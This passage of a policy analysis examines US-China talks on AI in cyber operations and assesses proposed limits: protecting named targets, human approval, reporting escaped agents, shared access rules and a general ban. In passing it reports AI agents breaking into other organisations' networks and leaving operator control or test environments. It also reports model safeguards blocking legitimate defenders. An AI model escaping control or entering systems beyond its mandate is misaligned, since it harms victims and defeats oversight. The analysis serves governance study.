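Russia is outside the US-China deal, although Vladimir Putin was also in Shenzhen and joined Trump and Xi in a declaration the same day. The three leaders repeated that nobody should fight a nuclear war and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no timetable, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Putin said the declaration set no ambitious goals and would not force countries to comply. *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* (Croucher, 2026) does not list AI among the points of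 agreement. Russia is one of the most active cyber powers, so a deal without it would leave hospitals in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe no safer from Russian operations.

Smaller states worry about what the two powers might decide for them. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face's staff tried to defend it with American models, but the models' safeguards blocked their requests. They used a Chinese open-weight model instead, the company's chief executive, Clement Delangue, told the UN Security Council. If Washington persuaded Beijing to restrict open-weight models, defenders in other countries could lose tools like it without having a say. China offered its own answer to such worries in July, when it launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy.

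### What supporters see in it

Supporters mostly agree that the results so far are thin. In the German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* (2026), published during the September summit, Dylan Welch advised keeping expectations low but argued that the two governments should build communication channels before the risks become harder to ignore. Officials who have never spoken will struggle to explain a runaway AI agent to each other in the first hour of a crisis. Wang Zichen, of a Beijing research institute, told the Associated Press that regular contact between working officials could make stability less dependent on two leaders getting along.

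Jeannette Chu, a former senior export control official at the US embassy in Beijing, gave a more hard-headed reason for talking. She told an audience in San Francisco that Americans learn from talks where Chinese AI is going, and that a country that stops talking cannot understand the other side's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it". This argument may persuade sceptics in Washington, but it also gives Chinese officials a good reason to say as little as possible.

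The two governments face some of the same criminals. Xinhua lists telephone and online fraud among the areas where their cooperation has produced results, and criminals with capable AI agents can rob Chinese banks as easily as American ones. But cooperation against criminals is hard to check from outside. In December 2015, under the new accord, China announced that it had arrested hackers for stealing the American personnel records. American investigators could not independently confirm that the people arrested were responsible, and the arrests let China present the theft as a crime rather than an act of state.

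Accidents are the most promising subject for agreement, since neither government gains from them, and China has less reason to see them as an American problem than it did in July. Welch includes Kimi-K3, made by the Chinese company Moonshot, among the models that acted outside the limits of safety tests. If more Chinese models do so, each government will have incidents to report and reason to worry if the other does not report its own.

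Other countries may also adopt a deal that two powers reach first. In 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union gave a disarmament committee in Geneva identical drafts of a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, and most countries eventually joined it. The 2015 accord spread faster, and within two months the G20 leaders, including Russia's, had endorsed nearly the same promise not to steal commercial secrets, though they added no better way to check compliance. Trump and Xi have not yet written a rule on AI incidents, but if they do, they could seek the same endorsement at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where they are due to meet again.

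## Specific limits on cyber AI tested against the obstacles

Trump and Xi have agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents, but not on what AI may do inside each other's networks. Researchers have suggested rules for such activity. Some of the most specific come from a dialogue between American and Chinese experts that the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run since 2019. Others come from Europe.

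Proposed limits range from protecting named targets, such as hospitals, to constraining offensive cyber AI as a whole. Each faces the obstacles that slowed the Geneva talks. Negotiators would have to define the limit, the leading powers would have to benefit from it, breaches would have to be detectable, and a forum would have to be able to adopt it.

| Proposed limit | Can negotiators define it? | Would the leading powers gain? | Would anyone notice a breach? | Who could adopt it? |
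|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI-enabled attacks on named targets | Yes for hospitals, with difficulty for nuclear command | Yes for hospitals and nuclear command, doubtful for power grids | Usually, once something stops working | UN members, as a voluntary norm |
| A person authorises destructive operations | Only loosely | A little, at low cost | Hardly ever | The United States and China |
| Notification when an AI agent escapes | Yes, with a short list of incidents | Yes | Sometimes | The United States and China, then other UN members |
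| Shared rules on access to strong models | Partly | The United States more than China | Yes for public models, no for private use | A few governments with AI companies or large markets |
| General ban on offensive cyber AI | No | No | Hardly ever | No existing forum |

### Protecting named targets

Csernatoni and Pawlak ask the EU to call for red lines on autonomous cyber operations against civilian critical infrastructure, hospitals and nuclear command systems, which carry warnings and orders for nuclear forces. Tianjiao Jiang, an associate professor at Fudan University in Shanghai, made a similar proposal in September in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI* (2026). *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (Baptista and Chen, 2026) reports that Jiang wants to prevent AI from attacking nuclear command systems autonomously and to protect energy,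 finance and healthcare.

Such a rule would bar governments, including their intelligence services and any hackers working on their instructions, from disrupting a listed system. A government whose hospitals lost their records could present its evidence, demand that the attack stop and ask the other parties to join it in imposing sanctions.

The word "autonomous" would weaken the rule, because an attacker could avoid it by having a person approve a few main steps, as the operators of the 2025 spying campaign did. Without the word, the rule would resemble the UN's 2015 norm on critical infrastructure. It could still improve on that norm by naming the protected systems and dropping the phrase that limits the norm to activity that is already illegal.

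Hospitals are easy to list as protected, but nuclear command networks are harder because no government will tell a rival which networks carry its nuclear orders, and some of the equipment also serves conventional forces. American early-warning satellites, for example, also detect conventional missiles. An AI agent could enter a protected network that its operators mistook for an ordinary military one.

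The nuclear powers still have a strong reason to accept a limit on intrusions into nuclear command, because a government that found an intruder there might conclude that an enemy was preparing to disable its forces. A limit on attacks against power grids would probably be harder to agree on. Russian hackers cut off electricity in parts of Ukraine in 2015 and 2016, and an army may regard a power station that supplies enemy bases as a lawful target. Governments might agree to protect grids only in peacetime.

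A blackout is obvious, though engineers may need days to establish that someone caused it. The rule would still not cover intruders who had not yet disrupted anything.

The UN's Global Mechanism could take up the idea. It has a group on emerging threats to critical infrastructure, led by Australia and Egypt, according to UNIDIR's *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security* (2026). In July, governments there described AI as a force multiplier that finds flaws faster and helps less capable attackers. But some participants also asked that the talks not duplicate discussions of AI elsewhere in the UN, and a reluctant government could use that argument to keep AI out. A rule that didn't mention AI would avoid this problem.

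Baptista and Chen report that neither Washington nor Beijing has publicly endorsed the Brookings and Tsinghua proposals. The EU funded the project behind Csernatoni and Pawlak's paper, but the paper is not an official EU position.

### Requiring a person's approval

Melanie Sisson, a senior fellow at Brookings, argues that only humans should be able to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on another country's nuclear command or strategically important infrastructure. An autonomous system could malfunction or exceed its instructions, and the victim might not be able to tell that nobody had ordered the attack. Csernatoni and Pawlak would require political approval and a written risk assessment for high-risk deployments.

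Each government would order its cyber forces to keep AI agents from taking any destructive step until a named official approved that step. The agents could still search for targets and enter networks.

The wording would let an official approve anything from a single deletion to a month of attacks. Jiang wants the two countries to agree on what "meaningful human control" means, so that they can't use the same words to justify different degrees of autonomy. But in *Chinese Perspectives on Arms Control and Strategic Stability in Emerging Technologies*, Jiang also says that defining the phrase will take more research on how armed forces actually use AI. According to *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI–nuclear nexus* (2025), a report from the Stockholm research institute SIPRI, the lack of a shared understanding is holding back norms on AI in nuclear forces too. "Destructive" is about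 as hard to define. Some old industrial controllers crash when scanned, so an agent that was only looking around could stop a water pump.

Both governments say they favour human control. In March a Chinese defence spokesperson said that weapon systems using AI must stay under human control, according to Xinhua's *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications* (2026), and Bessent described a similar understanding after the Shenzhen meeting. Commanders also have little wish to let software start a conflict.

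Governments will want to keep machines acting alone in defence. Jiang describes a case in which one country's defensive AI responds automatically to suspicious activity, and the other country mistakes the response for an attack and retaliates. A rule covering only attacks would not prevent this, but extending it to defence would take away the speed that makes AI useful to defenders.

A victim could not check whether an official had approved an attack, and a government accused of leaving the decision to software could sign an approval afterwards. The rule would therefore serve mainly as an instruction from each government to its own forces. The United States and China could add it to their 2024 statement on human control of nuclear weapons without involving other countries.

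### Reporting escaped agents

Notification is the only one of these limits that one government has formally proposed and another has accepted, at least in outline, through September's incident channel. Jiang wants a dedicated military hotline. Kyle Chan, in Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors*, wants formal and informal channels, which would also help if a criminal group disguised its attack as the other country's work.

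A full rule would bind the government of the country where the agent's operator is based, and would require only disclosure. The duty would begin when an agent escaped its operator's control and entered a system in another country. The government would name the system, say whether the agent had stopped and pass on the technical traces the victim needed to clean up. Jiang suggests that a government could describe an operation as accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. The last option matters most, because it would let a government report the incident before it knew what had happened.

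The governments have not said what they must report. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the American statement, which refers to "SI incidents", and the Chinese one, which refers to "AI incidents". *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the channel would cover serious incidents involving each country's models. Basing the duty on whose model was involved works badly for open-weight models. If a criminal in Brazil ran a Chinese model against an American bank, officials in Beijing would probably know nothing about it. It would be better to base the duty on where the operator is and to list a few reportable events, such as an agent leaving a sealed test environment or entering another organisation's network.

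Both powers gain from such a rule because they give up little by accepting it. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, points out that the dialogue and channel would not restrain AI development or change the balance of power, and that they have no enforcement or verification. Lonergan therefore treats them as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that make accidental escalation less likely, rather than as arms control.

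A government could abuse the system by blaming a spying operation on an escaped agent. It could not do this often, because each time it would be admitting that it had lost control of its software.

Victims would miss many breaches, as at least two did when Anthropic's models broke in. But an unreported escape leaves the victim no worse off than having no rule, so weak detection matters less here than in an agreement to give up a weapon.

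The harder problem is whether anyone would answer an alert. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, whom Baptista and Chen quote, says that nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk to the Americans until the leadership has decided on a response, which may take days. In Washington, several agencies share responsibility for AI and national security, while in China the foreign ministry's arms control department handles it. Public statements do not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

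The two governments could let technical staff send a first notice without political approval, and practise doing so. In *Before the first AI crisis*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue that the governments need a habit of talking to each other. Other countries could join later through the UN, which already has a directory of national contacts for cyber incidents.

### Sharing rules on access

Chan also wants the United States and China to agree on safety guidelines for releasing AI models, including limits on the help that models give with cyberattacks. Without shared guidelines, criminals could turn to whichever country's models had the fewest restrictions, which Chan calls "safety arbitrage". The two governments would also share information about people who had tried to misuse models, such as their prompts and patterns of behaviour.

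Companies would do most of the work by filtering requests, vetting customers and closing accounts the other country reports. Csernatoni and Pawlak would extend oversight to the services attackers need to operate at scale, including cloud computing, hosting and payments. They also want clear legal authority for cutting off hostile users.

Negotiators could agree on a list of requests that every public model must refuse, so they would not have to measure each model's abilities. Drafting the list would be difficult, since attackers and defenders ask for many of the same things, but companies' existing filters offer a starting point. Checking compliance would be fairly easy, because American testers could send the listed requests to Chinese models and Chinese testers could do the same with American ones. Neither side could test models that a company supplied privately to its own government.

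The two countries' interests diverge more. Qi Haotian, a Chinese participant in the dialogue, supports cooperation and names AI-enabled intrusion as a high-risk use. But Qi opposes broad limits on the spread of AI capabilities and suggests starting with filters for chemical and biological requests, not cyber ones. Users can strip the filters from an open-weight model, so an effective rule would also have to restrict the publication of such models, which Chinese developers have reason to resist. Trump has warned that broad restraints could give China an advantage.

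So far the governments plan only to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models, EconoTimes reports.

### A general ban

Csernatoni and Pawlak suggest that the EU could push for international constraints on autonomous cyber weapons, like those governments have discussed for lethal ones. The strictest version of this idea would be a complete ban, which they do not ask for. It would forbid every government to develop or use AI for offensive cyber operations, and entitle the others to respond if they had evidence of such use.

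A ban would fail because no definition could separate attack from defense when both use the same model to find flaws. It would also take away tools governments already use. The American cyber strategy of March 2026 promotes AI-enabled tools for disrupting adversaries. Csernatoni and Pawlak cite Google's finding that APT28, a hacking group backed by the Russian government, used a program that queried an openly available AI model during operations against Ukrainian targets. Google also found state-sponsored groups from China, Iran and North Korea misusing its Gemini models. A government that ran its own model could hide a violation for years.

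No existing forum is well suited to negotiating a ban. The CCW deals with conventional weapons. In October the UN was launching an initiative on military uses of AI, according to ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026), and *AI in the Military Domain* (Vestner and Cleobury, 2026) had already described UN discussions as adding a new forum on the subject. But civilian intelligence agencies do much of states' hacking, and a military forum might not cover them. The committee on the cybercrime convention can make decisions by vote, and a UN meeting in January will consider negotiating a protocol. But that convention deals with criminals, and Propp sees the meeting as another opportunity for Russia to advance its efforts to control information.

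Csernatoni and Pawlak themselves say that pushing for constraints would work only if backed by credible deterrence, and that Europe has a capability gap. A scholar quoted by Fudan University said that tiered, verifiable safeguards were more feasible than a total ban on lethal autonomous weapons. The same comparison applies at least as strongly to software.

### Does the sceptics' case carry over from biology?

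Lewis dismisses calls for an international agreement on AI and biological weapons as "disconnected from reality". Lewis argues that the parties to an agreement must share a sense of danger, as American and Soviet leaders did after the Cuban Missile Crisis, and agree that the danger needs addressing. Lewis also thinks there must be few parties, because each additional one makes agreement harder, and therefore considers the UN the wrong place to start. Jiang, by contrast, has called for agreement within the UN on red lines for military AI.

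Much of this applies to cyber operations. The break-ins by AI agents in 2026 alarmed officials, but no leader is known to have had to decide whether one was the start of a war. Lewis also warns that China may enter talks to slow the United States down. That fear is reasonable for capability thresholds or access rules, where each side would try to aim the limit at the other's strengths. It is a weaker objection to notification, because reporting an accident does not slow anyone's research.

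Lewis wrote on 31 August that China and Russia seemed unwilling to discuss AI risks seriously with the United States. Part of that argument is now out of date, because China agreed to a dialogue and an incident channel less than four weeks later. But China has not agreed to any limit on what its own AI may do, and Russia is not part of the arrangement.

The points specific to biology carry over less well. Lewis argues that biological weapons are easy to make but hard to use, because they may infect the attacker, and that AI does not change this. Governments have no such inhibition about hacking, which they already do routinely. AI makes it easier, so the danger is more immediate than in biology, but governments would also have more to give up by accepting limits. Lewis also asks what would supplement agreements like the binding 1972 treaty on biological weapons, whereas only voluntary norms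 cover states' own cyber operations.

Lewis also opposes letting companies negotiate as equals with states, fearing that talks would turn into seminars. But an agreement on cyber AI could not leave companies out entirely, because they run the filters and hold the records of an escape.

Other sceptics address AI and cyber more directly. *AI In Cyber And The UN’s Role In Competitive Global Disorder* concludes that UN work and small coalitions will have limited impact as long as the main AI cyber powers will not accept meaningful constraints. Michael O'Hanlon of Brookings supports Chan's proposals but notes that computers lack the large, distinctive facilities that make arms control easier. He also doubts that such cooperation will be enough if the major powers use advanced technologies against each other.

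These objections are decisive against a general ban and strong against access rules that would restrict open-weight models. They are weaker against notification, which does not require a government to give up a capability. Waiting for a crisis to frighten governments into agreement also has a drawback, because the measure is then missing during that crisis. Washington and Moscow needed a hotline during the 1962 missile crisis but did not open one until 1963.

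### What middle powers could do without them

Lewis thinks an agreement on AI without China has limited value. Countries that lack the strongest models and are outside the American-Chinese talks still have reason to seek one. *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026), from the London think tank Chatham House, draws on earlier cyber crises to argue that these middle powers are stronger together. William Hague (2026), a former British foreign secretary, wants them to build shared norms on new threats and smaller networks of cooperation. Cambridge University's Bennett School (2026) describes a "third path" in which small coalitions gain bargaining power by adopting national rules that differ but achieve equivalent results.

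A pledge among these countries not to attack hospitals would change little, because few of them would do so anyway. Rules for their markets could achieve more. Each country could require any company selling a frontier model there to tell the national cyber agency within a day if one of the company's agents entered a system in that country. A developer that wanted customers in Europe, Japan and Canada would have to comply, and neither Washington nor Beijing could veto the rule. The rule would not cover intelligence agencies, or developers that sell nothing in those countries.
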